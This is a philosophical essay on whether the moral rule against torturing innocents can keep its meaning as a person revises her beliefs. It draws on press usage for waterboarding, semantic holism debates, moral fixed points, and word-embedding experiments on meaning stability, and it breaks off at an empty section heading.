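In a reply quoted in The American Prospect's *Coda NYT Torture*, Bill Keller, executive editor of *The New York Times*, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious" for concentrating on whether reporters used a "politically correct term of art". According to HuffPost's *Torture and the Times*, a spokesman for the paper explained that when using a word amounts to taking sides in a political dispute, the paper generally gives readers the information to decide for themselves. He added that its reporters described waterboarding vividly and mentioned that international covenants and American tradition condemned it as torture. Such reporting got little credit under the study's rules, which treated a plain description as no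 characterisation. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Newspapers and Waterboarding*, Desai accepted that the findings could mean that newspapers had moved anything resembling opinion to their opinion pages.

The practice did not last. HuffPost reports that over two years up to 2012, *The New York Times* chose "torture" over a euphemism 60.4% of the time. In *Dean Baquet, Times Executive Editor, on the Word "Torture"*, Baquet (2014), then new in the job, announced a change of policy and gave two reasons. Much more was now known, including that the CIA had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. And because the Justice Department had made clear it would not prosecute, the disputed legal meaning mattered less than the common one, which he gave as "the intentional infliction of pain to make someone talk". That definition fits interrogation, but like the one in *Webster's*, it excludes torture for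 fun.

### Which explanation fits

A change in the meaning of "torture" does not explain the newspapers' usage well. If the word had acquired a stricter sense at *The New York Times*, the newspaper would have stopped applying it to waterboarding anywhere, but one of the two articles that used the word after 2002 was about Chile. The newspaper's editorial writers also kept the old sense. Desai and colleagues found that 11 of its 20 editorials on the subject between 2005 and 2008 called waterboarding torture or implied it. News reporters and editorial writers at the same newspaper presumably understood the word in the same way.

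New beliefs about facts explain only a little more. Baquet was right that the public learned a great deal about the CIA's programme over the decade. But the study counted articles that discussed waterboarding, and reporters in 2005 didn't need to know the programme's details to know that waterboarding makes people feel they are drowning. Earlier reporters had called it torture with much the same information.

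The spokesman's reply makes it more likely that, at least after 2002, reporters stopped using "torture" in print without necessarily changing their minds about whether it applied. The difference between foreign and American cases might otherwise suggest misapplication, with reporters using one standard for other countries and another for their own. None of the three explanations covers reporters who avoid a word they may still think applies, because all three depend on a person's words expressing her verdict. So the study is poor evidence about what "torture" meant to anyone, although it is good evidence that people can stop applying a moral word to a practice while its meaning stays the same.

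The 2002 memo is harder to classify because it gives some support to all three explanations. It presented its definition as what the law already meant. If that was wrong, an externalist would say the memo misapplied a word whose reference had not changed. If officials then adopted the definition, they gave "torture" a new meaning within the government, at least for legal purposes. Beliefs about facts also played a part, because the department's lawyers approved waterboarding partly on the basis of the CIA's assurances about its effects.

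None of this requires holism, because the lawyers changed the standard for one word by arguing about that word. The attacks of September 2001 may well have given them a motive to define "torture" narrowly, but a motive for redefining a word need not be part of what the word means. If a grocer starts labelling small eggs "medium" because his costs have risen, he changes what "medium" means on his boxes, but it still describes only the size of the eggs. A holist might reply that the attacks changed the lawyers' beliefs about terrorism, and that those beliefs changed what "torture" meant to them, but this may be mistaking a motive for part of the meaning.

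It can be hard to tell a dispute about facts from one about words. At his 2007 Senate confirmation hearing for US attorney general, Michael Mukasey agreed that torture was unconstitutional but would not say whether waterboarding was torture. In the recording broadcast by WNYC Studios, he said he didn't know what the technique involved, which would make his uncertainty factual. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called the answer "purely semantic". Either way, Mukasey could affirm the general prohibition without deciding whether it covered waterboarding.

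### Verdicts that shift without a new belief

A person's verdicts can also shift when nobody has offered her a definition or a new fact about the case. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as ethics board members and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers used other people's earlier ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant described as an itch remedy that in fact causes itching.

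Half the students saw the three kinds of proposal in equal numbers throughout. For the other half, after the first 96 proposals, the researchers reduced the share of unethical ones in stages from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the first group was about as likely to reject them at the end as at the beginning.

The team found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue. In the experiments with dots, it persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. When the researchers increased the number of blue dots instead, people called fewer of the borderline ones blue. The researchers didn't try this with ethical judgments. If those work the same way, someone surrounded by atrocities might come to count fewer acts as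 torture, while someone in a peaceful society might count more.

Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports a later study led by Sean Devine. It gave evidence that seeing a disproportionate number of thin bodies can change what women regard as a normal weight. This makes the effect look more general, though the study didn't retest the ethical version.

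Levari and colleagues call the effect "concept change", but their experiments can't show that the students meant something new by "unethical". The students may have kept the same standard and applied it badly, because a mildly dubious proposal looks worse after a long run of harmless ones. The researchers lean towards this view when they write that the change happened "when it should not have". They don't think every such shift is a mistake. A shopper may reasonably accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Gilbert said the same in the Harvard Gazette interview *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018).

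Misapplying the torture rule would be bad enough for someone who holds it. She could start judging borderline acts differently even if the rule's meaning and her web of belief stayed the same, and the results with dots suggest that a warning might not stop her. But the shift reported in the ethical experiment concerned ambiguous proposals, so she has much more reason to worry about how she judges sleep deprivation than about how she judges burning a captive for amusement.

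## Whether some inferences can be fixed as part of a moral word's meaning

One can resist the argument that every revision changes the torture rule by denying its second premise, that no principled line separates the inferences belonging to a word's meaning from all the others. Suppose that the inference from "he tortured an innocent for fun" to "he did wrong" belongs to the meaning of "wrong", and that inferences about bus timetables and nerve fibres don't. Then most of what a person learns doesn't change the rule, and if she ever gives up that inference, she has stopped using "wrong" in its old sense. Defenders of this view must explain the distinction between changing one's mind and changing one's meaning, which Quine thought nobody had done. They also need a reason to count this particular inference as part of the word's meaning.

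### Not believing and not understanding

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, object that Quine asks too much. As they read him, he wants a strict definition of "analytic" that uses none of the related terms, such as "synonymous" and "necessary", and when he can't find one he concludes that there is no distinction to define. Few words could meet this standard. One of their examples is the group that includes "morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules". Perhaps nobody can define one of these expressions without using another, but hardly anyone thinks they are senseless.

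Grice and Strawson also point out that philosophers largely agree about which statements are analytic, including statements they have never seen before. If people sort new cases in the same way, the cases must differ in some way. But they admit that these people could still be wrong about what the difference is. Astrologers, for example, agree about who is a Scorpio, but Scorpios differ from other people only in their birthdays. So the agreement shows that philosophers use "analytic" to mark some difference between statements, but not that the difference is truth by meaning alone.

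They explain the distinction with two conversations. In the first, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a technical part of logic. His listener doesn't believe him, but if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it, the listener would have to admit that the claim was true. In the second, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult. He insists that he isn't joking, and that he doesn't mean the child is unusually sensible or has stopped growing. Eventually the listener will conclude that she doesn't understand him, and no child he could produce would persuade her that what he said was literally true.

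This test gives a fairly clear answer for some inferences with moral words. Someone who says that a woman knowingly committed a theft and is innocent of it sounds like the man who says that a three-year-old is an adult. The result is less clear for "they tortured an innocent man for fun, and it wasn't wrong". Most listeners would look for another interpretation, perhaps that the speaker was describing a scene in a film. If he ruled that out, they would be appalled, but they would understand him. The test therefore better supports treating "innocent people did not do it" as part of the meaning of "innocent" than treating the wrongness of torture for fun as part of the meaning of "wrong".

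### A test for changes of meaning

Grice and Strawson can accept Quine's claim that people might give up any statement. They think people can give up a statement either by admitting that it is false or by changing or dropping a concept, but can give up an analytic statement only in the second way. A follower of Quine will ask how to tell the two ways apart. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, tries to answer using a principle that many of Quine's followers accept.

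The principle comes from Bayesian theories of belief, which treat confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Write cr₁(S) for a person's confidence in sentence S at an earlier time, cr₂(S) for her confidence in it later, and cr₁(S | E) for how confident she was at the earlier time in S on the supposition that E is true. If E sums up everything she learns in between, then

cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E).

In other words, once she has the evidence, she should believe what she previously thought she should if she got it. Chalmers argues that this principle holds for a sentence only while the sentence keeps its content. If a fully rational person violates the principle with a sentence that contains no words like "I" or "now", the sentence's meaning must have changed.

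In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. When shown evidence of a tidy, unmarried man of 25, he replies that the man is not a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. If Fred would have said the same about a description of such a man before seeing the evidence, he has had an odd understanding of "bachelor" all along. If he would have counted the man as a bachelor, and he is fully rational, he now means something else by the word.

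The same test applies to Anna, who came to think that torture requires pain like that of organ failure. Suppose that on Monday her confidence that waterboarding is torture is 0.95. A friend asks whether it would still be torture if doctors found that it never causes such pain. She replies that the terror is enough, and her confidence on that supposition is 0.9. On Tuesday she reads a study with this finding, and her confidence that waterboarding is torture falls to 0.1. The principle required it to be 0.9, so if she has reasoned faultlessly, the meaning of "torture" has changed for her. But if her confidence on that supposition had already been 0.1 on Monday, then torture, as she used the word, already required such pain, and on Tuesday she learned that waterboarding doesn't cause it.

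The test requires that Anna reasoned faultlessly, which limits what it can establish about real people. Chalmers can set irrational people aside, since it is no surprise that they hold on to whatever beliefs they like. Someone worried about Anna can't, because Anna may have misapplied the word after reading a bad argument. The test distinguishes a changed meaning from a changed belief about facts, but to distinguish a changed meaning from a mistake, we also need another way to tell whether she reasoned well.

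The test can also miss changes in meaning. Topey, in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, gives the example of someone who is certain that all equilateral triangles are equiangular. If "equilateral" came to mean "equiangular" for her, she would still be certain of the sentence. Similarly, a person who treats the torture rule as a moral fixed point will be almost certain of it before and after every revision, even if its words change meaning. The test therefore has to use sentences about particular cases, such as "waterboarding is torture".

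### Good and bad reasons for changing a word

Topey also argues that Chalmers's test will not persuade followers of Quine, because they can deny that a fully rational person ever breaks the principle. People can have good or bad reasons for changing how they use a word. If Fred kept his sentence true by deciding that it would now mean that Jupiter is larger than Mercury, he would surely have made some kind of mistake. Perhaps meeting a tidy man of 25 is also a bad reason to restrict "bachelor" to men over 30, in which case Fred isn't fully rational. If it is a good reason, a fully rational Fred would have seen beforehand that such evidence would justify the change, so he would already have been highly confident in the sentence on the supposition that he got the evidence. A fully rational person doesn't break the principle in either case, so there is no violation for a change of meaning to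 explain.

This depends on a particular view of what people do when they suppose something. Topey imagines hearing several thousand English speakers say that not all vixens are foxes. Anyone who heard this would have strong evidence that other people use "vixen" differently, and should change their own use and reject the sentence "all vixens are foxes". Topey thinks that someone who merely supposes this has happened should also reject the sentence on that supposition.

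An old riddle, which asks how many legs a dog has if people call its tail a leg, suggests otherwise. The traditional answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one, although someone who adopted the new usage could truly say "five". People who hear the riddle understand both answers, so they seem able to suppose that others speak differently while keeping their own language fixed. Topey allows readers to reject the view of supposition that the riddle challenges, but argues that Quine's followers have their own reasons to accept it. They deny that anyone can cleanly separate choosing a language from discovering facts, and they think that practical considerations bear on both. Topey therefore concludes only that Chalmers's argument gives Quine's followers no reason of their own to accept changes of meaning. Other people may still find the distinction unproblematic, and Topey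 is inclined to agree with them.

A practical advantage of Topey's proposal is that a critic of the Justice Department's 2002 memo can object that health statutes were a bad reason to adopt its standard of pain, without first deciding whether the lawyers changed the meaning of "torture" or made a mistake about it. But this kind of criticism protects a rule only against revisions made for bad reasons. Topey's view would allow someone to narrow "torture" for a good reason, so it does not protect the torture rule enough for someone who wants it to stay the same through every revision.

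### Concepts that cannot change

In 2014 the metaethicists Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offered a theory that starts from concepts rather than words. On their view, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about something, not an idea in someone's head. It exists whether or not anyone uses it, and any number of people can share it. Each concept has an essence, the features without which it would not be that concept.

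Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, sets out their definition of a conceptual truth. A proposition of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth when the essence of the concept F guarantees that F applies to everything that falls under the concept x. For example, if the concept of being wrong must, by its essence, apply to every "recreational slaughter of a fellow person", then it is a conceptual truth that such slaughter is wrong.

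Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call substantive moral propositions that are true in this way "moral fixed points", whether or not anybody intends to keep believing them. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) list Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's reasons for thinking that such propositions exist. If the propositions are true, they are necessarily true, and if people can know them, they can do so without observation. Denying them tends to bewilder people. And a system of norms that left them out would not be a moral system, just as a game without a ball would not be football. "Wrong" in these propositions means *pro tanto* wrong, so something else might outweigh the wrong. The torture rule is stronger because it includes the word "never".

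On this theory, propositions cannot change, but a person can change which propositions she accepts and which proposition her sentence expresses. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that the concept of being wrong could not have been about anything except wrongness, but they grant that the word "wrong" could have been about something else. Words do sometimes come to express different concepts. "Awful" once meant "inspiring awe", and English speakers later began to use it for bad weather and bad cooking. The concept of inspiring awe stayed the same, but that did not prevent the word's meaning from changing.

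The theory therefore allows that the torture rule changes its meaning whenever its holder revises her other beliefs. A holist who believed in abstract concepts could say that each revision makes the sentence express a slightly different proposition. To rule this out, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would need to explain what links a word to a concept, which they deliberately leave open.

The same gap appears in what they say about an immoralist who sincerely calls recreational slaughter admirable. He may be using "admirable" in a nonmoral sense, perhaps for whatever promotes his own ends, and so express a different concept and not disagree with anyone about morality. Or he may mean it morally, in which case he has made a conceptual mistake. To choose between these explanations, they need to distinguish a changed meaning from a mistaken belief, and Quine's followers reject that distinction.

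The conceptual truth would not have stopped Anna's revisions either. She kept the inference from "he tortured an innocent for fun" to "he did wrong", but changed her view of which acts are torture and which people are innocent. Protecting the captive who belongs to the despised group would also require the inference from "he has done nothing wrong" to "he is innocent" to be part of the meaning of "innocent". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau discuss people who think that acts against an out-group, such as a conquered enemy, can't be wrong, and say that such people have a confused grasp of the concept of being wrong. But Anna may grasp that concept perfectly well. She agrees that burning innocent members of the group for fun would be wrong, but thinks that the group has no innocent members.

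### Rejecting the rule without changing its meaning

If it is a conceptual truth that torture for fun is wrong, people who deny it must be conceptually deficient. They may lack the concept of being wrong, misunderstand it or fail to see what it implies. Error theorists deny that torture for fun is wrong because they think there is no such property as wrongness. Ingram replies that error theorists share their concepts with the moral realists they oppose, and disagree only about what the world contains. If he is right, someone can stop inferring "wrong" from "torture for fun" and still mean what everyone else means by both expressions, so the inference is probably not part of their meaning.

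Evers and Streumer think the concepts guarantee only that *if anything is wrong*, recreational slaughter is wrong. They compare this to a Christian's view that no faith counts as Christianity unless it includes the claim that God rewards benevolence. The Christian may be right about what counts as Christianity, but it doesn't follow that God exists or rewards anyone. "Unmarried men are bachelors" is true without such an "if", because being a bachelor requires nothing beyond being an unmarried man. An error theorist can accept the conditional claim about slaughter, so a person could keep a conditional version of the torture rule through every revision and end up with no moral objection to torture.

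Evers and Streumer also imagine someone who has the concept "wrong-anti" instead of "wrong". She avoids acts that she judges wrong-anti and blames people who commit them, and she takes it to be a conceptual truth that stopping a recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If wrongness required only a concept and acts that satisfy it, her conceptual truth would seem as good as anyone else's. They use this example against the claim that the theory is a form of realism, but it also matters to someone with a moral fixed point, because the essence of a concept determines what follows from using it but gives nobody a reason to use that concept instead of a rival.

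*Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* (Kyriacou 2017) defends a milder form of the charge that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Kyriacou thinks that error theorists intuitively grasp that torturing children for fun is wrong, but resist this on reflection because they have accepted a theory that rules this out. Their ordinary mastery of the concept is intact, so he calls their deficiency "meta-conceptual". This concedes that someone can reject the sentence "torturing children for fun is wrong" and still use "wrong" competently. On Kyriacou's account, a person's immediate responses to cases seem to show that she has the concept more than the sentences she accepts on reflection do. It should then also be possible to accept the sentence without grasping the concept. Kyriacou suggests that callous or sadistic people may miss moral truths because of their character, and a guard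 who had grown callous might keep reciting the rule against torture after losing the responses that once gave him a grasp of it.

A looser way of building moral judgments into meaning avoids some of these difficulties. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, counts a principle as moral only if it belongs to a system that includes "almost all" of certain moral fixed points. This is closer to ordinary use, since one shocking exception rarely leads people to deny that someone has a morality. But "almost all" allows any one of the fixed points to be dropped, including the rule against torture. A similar objection applies to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's argument from what counts as a moral system, because they require such a system to include only a sufficiently wide range of the fixed points.

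### Building wrongness into the act

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau developed their theory further with John Bengson in *The Moral Universe* (2024). They still hold that some moral truisms are conceptual truths, and they count the prohibition on wanton torture of innocents as a moral platitude. They also argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is "part and parcel of what they are". On this view, a complete account of what wanton torture is would include its wrongness, much as a complete account of a triangle would include its three sides. Philosophers call such an account a real definition because it defines a thing rather than a word.

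The earlier theory left open whether any deeper principle lay behind the fixed points. The book by Bengson and colleagues proposes one, that right and wrong depend on whether people treat what has worth, such as someone's well-being, in a fitting way. Bengson and colleagues still say that people who deny the moral truisms have conceptual deficiencies, but they follow this with "a plea for humility".

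If they are right, wanton torture is wrong because of what it is, and no change in anyone's language or beliefs could alter that. They would also have a better answer to the person who uses "wrong-anti", since they could deny that stopping a slaughter has the nature she attributes to it. But Anna's difficulty remains, because the essence of a kind of act doesn't settle whether her word "torture" still refers to that kind after she has raised the level of pain it requires. If it does, waterboarding for fun may be wrong by its nature while she sincerely denies that it is torture.

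### Certainties that people show in what they do

Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein locate moral certainty outside the meanings of moral words. On Pleasants's view, the certainty that killing innocent people is wrong shows itself mainly in conduct. The thought of killing a slow waiter never occurs to an annoyed customer, so he has no need to reject it on the grounds that killing is wrong. Laves, in *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, describes such certainties as unreflective and non-propositional, which means that having one doesn't consist in accepting a statement. If so, the argument about inferential role doesn't apply to them, because there is no statement whose meaning a revision could change.

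It is then hard to say what the certainty covers. Roman crowds enjoyed watching executioners burn condemned prisoners or set wild animals on them. Their behaviour doesn't settle whether they shared Pleasants's certainty but made an exception for criminals, or had a different certainty, as Brice might say. Without a statement of the certainty, we can't settle the question from its wording either.

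*Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties* (Fairhurst 2019) argues that a certainty with many exceptions and suspensions is a serious problem for Pleasants. It uses two cases of euthanasia to cast doubt on the wrongness of killing innocent people. The torture rule is less vulnerable to this objection, because a doctor may believe that ending a patient's life is kind, but nobody tortures for fun out of kindness. Exceptions to the torture rule are more likely to come from disputes about who is innocent, as they might have done in Rome.

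Wittgenstein allowed that certainties might not last. In *On Certainty*, notes from the last year and a half of his life, he compares them to the bed of a river. Some propositions harden and channel others that remain fluid, but over time hard ones can become fluid and fluid ones can harden. He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift in the bed, but says there is no sharp division between them. The bank is partly sand, which the river washes away and deposits elsewhere, and partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all.

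This picture supports a more modest reply to the second premise. Some beliefs guide how people judge the rest, even though no sharp line separates the two groups, so a holist can't infer that all beliefs play the same part in giving words their meaning. But this fixity is only temporary, since a moral rule could be part of the bed for centuries and still shift. Wittgenstein also remarks that when people's practices with language change, so do their concepts and the meanings of their words.

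People can stop being certain of something without any change in what their words mean. In *On Certainty*, one of Wittgenstein's examples of something people were sure of was that nobody had ever been to the moon. The book appeared in 1969, the year people first walked there, and "moon" kept its meaning. In the same way, people might lose their certainty that torturing innocents for fun is wrong while still understanding every word of the rule as they always had.

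## How much change in meaning holism really implies

Suppose there is no principled way to separate the inferences that give "innocent" its meaning from those that don't, so that all a person's beliefs help determine what she means by it. The torture rule might still survive most changes in those beliefs. Some holists think a word usually keeps exactly the same meaning while the beliefs around it change. Others accept that its meaning changes constantly but think the changes are too small to matter, or affect only one part of its meaning.

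### Making most of a person's beliefs true

Jackman's moderate holism draws on the work of Donald Davidson. Davidson argued that an interpreter who is trying to work out what a stranger's words mean by watching her behaviour and surroundings has to assume that she is mostly right. If she says a certain word whenever it rains, the interpreter should take it to mean "rain", because taking it to mean "sunshine" would make her wrong every time. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Jackman uses N. L. Wilson's version, on which words refer to whatever makes most of a speaker's beliefs true.

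Suppose Anna has ten beliefs about torture, all equally important to her. Her word "torture" might refer to a broad kind of act, inflicting extreme suffering, or to a narrow kind, inflicting pain like that of organ failure. Three of her beliefs are true on either reading. She believes that burning a captive is torture, that slapping one isn't, and that torturing innocents for fun is always wrong. Five are true only on the broad reading. She believes that waterboarding, mock executions, keeping someone awake for days and shutting someone in a box for days are torture, and that she uses the word as other people do. The other two are true only on the narrow reading. She doesn't know that the police in her city and her grandfather, a prison guard, kept prisoners awake for days, so she believes that the police have never tortured anyone and that her grandfather never did.

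Eight of these beliefs are true on the broad reading and five on the narrow reading, so "torture" refers to the broad kind of act. Anna then decides that keeping someone awake isn't torture, and later that waterboarding isn't either. Each time, she replaces a belief that is true only on the broad reading with one that is true only on the narrow reading.

| Anna's revisions | True on the broad reading | True on the narrow reading | What "torture" refers to |
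|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | The broad kind |
| One | 7 | 6 | The broad kind |
| Two | 6 | 7 | The narrow kind |

After the first revision, Anna is wrong about sleep deprivation, and her rule still forbids inflicting it on innocents for fun. The second revision changes what "torture" refers to, so both of her new beliefs become true and the rule no longer forbids either practice. The rule also stops forbidding mock executions for fun, although she still calls them torture and would quote the rule against them. The second revision would feel the same to her as the first.

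Real people have far more than ten beliefs about torture, so two revisions would rarely be enough to change what the word refers to. The extra weight that Jackman gives to central beliefs also makes reference more stable. If someone mistakes salamanders for lizards, his word "lizard" still doesn't refer to salamanders, because that would falsify his more central beliefs that all lizards are reptiles and that he means what zoologists mean by the word. If Anna's belief that she uses "torture" as other people do counts three times as much as each of her other beliefs, the broad reading starts ahead by 10 to 5. It still leads by 8 to 7 after two revisions, but falls behind, 7 to 8, after a third. A weight of seven would keep it ahead whatever she decided about the four practices, but other people's use of the word would then settle what hers refers to.

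Anna can't hold the reference steady by treating the torture rule as a moral fixed point, because the rule is true on both readings. Any weight she gives it adds the same amount to both totals, so the gap between them doesn't change.

### How strange beliefs about torture can be

Charity also limits how far a person's beliefs can depart from everyone else's and still be about torture. Suppose someone says that parents torture toddlers to make them laugh, that it does no harm, and that toddlers usually ask for more. An interpreter should conclude that by "torture" she means tickling, since nearly everything she says with the word would otherwise be false. So nobody can reverse all her beliefs about torture and still have beliefs about it. A person who goes past this limit has stopped talking about torture rather than made a mistake about it, and the rule she recites now forbids something else.

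Davidson applied the same principle to values. *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* explains that he thought two people could disagree about what is desirable only if they already agreed about much of it. He also expected people who understood each other and had the non-moral facts right to agree on basic values. If the wrongness of torturing innocents for fun were one of these, anyone who could discuss values at all would have to accept it.

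Lillehammer grants Davidson's theory of interpretation but argues that it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The values an interpreter can't do without are mostly formal, such as consistency and acting to serve one's aims, and Davidson himself placed fairness and justice far from them. An interpreter can understand someone who rejects any particular moral judgment, provided they agree about enough else. A sadist who keeps his promises, loves his children and knows that burning hurts is easy enough to understand, so charity doesn't require an interpreter to assume that he accepts the torture rule.

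### Meanings that are nearly the same

Other holists admit that the meaning of "torture" changes with every revision but reply that the old and new meanings are nearly the same. Gilbert Harman and Block have both proposed asking how similar two meanings are rather than whether they are identical. On this view, Anna's old and new rules are similar but not identical in meaning. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions on which meanings should be compared.

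Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that even a perfect measure of similarity might be of little use. Expressions with similar meanings, unlike those with the same meaning, may not apply to the same things. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a man in a coma is still alive. Small differences can also matter a great deal, as when two landscapes are alike except that one has a hungry tiger in it. This objection is especially serious for moral rules. "Never torture innocent adults for fun" is very close in meaning to the torture rule, but it doesn't protect children.

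A strict holist also can't explain the similarity by pointing to beliefs Anna has kept, because the words in them have changed meaning too. For this reason, Fodor and Lepore think judging whether meanings are similar raises the same difficulties as judging whether they are identical.

Jackman has an answer. On his account, Anna's old and new beliefs can have the same truth conditions, meaning that the same circumstances would make them true. Her two conceptions of torture are similar to the extent that they include beliefs with the same truth conditions. But this works only if most of her words still refer to the same things, so it doesn't help a holist who has no account of how they do.

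Eric Lormand tried to solve the problem by giving each word many meanings, which he calls units. Each unit is a rough test for applying the word. A child called Larry might apply "bird" to feathered flying animals, to things his mother calls "a bird", and to things similar enough to birds he has already met. His brother Moe might use only the test of what their mother calls "a bird". Because they share that unit, they can still agree or disagree about birds.

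But units consist of concepts, and on a holist view the meanings of those concepts change too. Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, trace how a change would spread. If Larry learns something new about feathers, his first test changes, and so does "bird". Since he believes that birds are animals, "animal" changes, then "human", then "mommy", and then the test that he shared with Moe. They also point out that sharing units isn't the same as sharing a meaning. If Larry wrongly believes that birds croak and that a girl called Susie is afraid of them, his "bird" may have more in common with Moe's "frog" than with Moe's "bird".

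Lormand suggests that a few basic concepts might have meanings that don't depend on the rest, or that a word's reference could count as one more of its meanings. Margolis and Laurence accept that this would bring some stability, but all of it would come from the part of the theory that isn't holistic. Similarly, if a person tests innocence partly by asking whether a court would call someone innocent, her test stays the same only if "court" keeps its meaning.

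### Measuring similarity with word embeddings

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, look to computational linguistics for the missing measure of similarity. They use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Embeddings represent meaning holistically, because each word's list depends on its relations to other words. Large language models build on the same technique.

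In their toy illustration, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". Each list defines a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each count. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It equals the sum of the products of matching counts, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

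Fodor and Lepore had criticised an earlier proposal of this kind by Paul Churchland because closeness in such a space depends on which dimensions one chooses. They also asked how to compare people whose spaces have different dimensions. One person's concept of Nebraska might have a position on a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, but someone who had never heard of Guadalajara would lack that dimension.

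Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's distance from other words matters in their models, not its position in the space. If someone rotated the whole space, every word would move but keep its neighbours. They therefore distinguish absolute instability, in which a word's position changes, from differential instability, in which its distances from other words change. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. They look for it by comparing lists of a word's nearest neighbours, which is possible even between spaces with different dimensions.

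They built their first model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long, by counting the words that occur within ten places of each word. They then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", just under 1,500 words long, and repeated the calculation. Stein uses "glass" only twice, whereas Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. The nearest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order. Its similarity to each of them changed only slightly, rising from 0.9523 to 0.9528 for "understand", for example.

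The second experiment started with 372,194 Wikipedia articles, containing about 143 million words. It used Word2vec, a method that trains a small neural network to predict missing words and takes each word's list of numbers from the network. The team then added the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which increased the text by about 15%. "Can" kept the same ten neighbours, though the last two changed places. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed more but still kept seven of its ten neighbours. Word2vec begins with random numbers, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different results, and chance may explain part of the change.

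Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. This is mildly encouraging for someone with a moral fixed point, because "innocent" and "wrong" are common words. But a word can keep its neighbours while the things it refers to change. In the Wikipedia model, "can" and "must" have a similarity of 0.89, although what people can do is very different from what they must do. By this measure, a law that guards "can" torture prisoners might look much like a law that they "must".

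The lists also identify neighbours by their spelling. If "guilty" comes to cover the children of wrongdoers, "innocent" may still have "guilty" as a close neighbour while applying to fewer people. Adding text to a collection also isn't much like changing one's mind, since Hemingway's story doesn't contradict Stein's novel, whereas Anna's new beliefs about waterboarding contradict her old ones. The experiments are good evidence that a holistic system needn't change everywhere when one part changes, but the forbidden set could still change even if the neighbours stay the same.

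### How small changes add up

Even if each revision changes a meaning only slightly, many revisions may change it completely. Suppose each one turns the vector for "torture" by 5 degrees. After one revision, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.996, so the meaning has hardly changed. But if later revisions keep turning the vector the same way, its cosine with the original falls to 0.87 after 6 revisions, 0.5 after 12 and 0 after 18, when it has turned 90 degrees. By this measure, the original and final meanings are then no longer similar at all.

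These figures are only an illustration, and the result depends on every turn going the same way. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, 18 turns of 5 degrees in random directions would leave the cosine at about 0.93 on average, or an angle of roughly 21 degrees. The meanings of a person who learns things as they come along may drift in this random way. Steady pressure is a greater risk to her, such as working for an agency that benefits each time "torture" covers less. Common words do change meaning in the long run. Grindrod and colleagues mention "wanting", which mainly meant "lacking" at the start of the twentieth century and now mainly means "desiring".

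Anna could detect a steady drift by comparing what she means now with what she meant at the beginning. If she required a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two, she would notice a problem at the sixth revision, whereas she would never notice one by comparing each meaning only with the one before. But she would need a record of what she originally meant, because if she remembers only the old sentences, she will understand them in the new way.

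It is also unclear how much similarity is enough. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree, or that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain. They imagine a man who says he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. He and the cook may have understood "peas" differently for years without noticing. Someone whose meaning for "torture" has changed over ten years would find the difference even harder to notice, because her earlier self can't complain.

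A proposal by David Lewis could prevent this kind of drift. As Block describes it, a person's use of a word has to fit most of a set of inferences. Suppose that the set for "innocent" contains three inferences, from "he is innocent" to "he didn't do it", to "he doesn't deserve punishment" and to "he is no threat". Then a person means innocent by the word if she accepts any two of them. She can give up one and still disagree with other people about innocence, and she will still mean innocent by the word however many small changes she makes to her other beliefs.

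But two people could both meet this standard and still disagree about whom to protect. A sleepwalker holding a knife may count as innocent for someone who accepts only A and B, but not for someone who accepts only A and C. Block similarly warns that a looser definition is more likely to fit more than one thing. Someone also has to choose the set of inferences, which molecularists have found very hard to do.

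### Keeping part of the meaning steady

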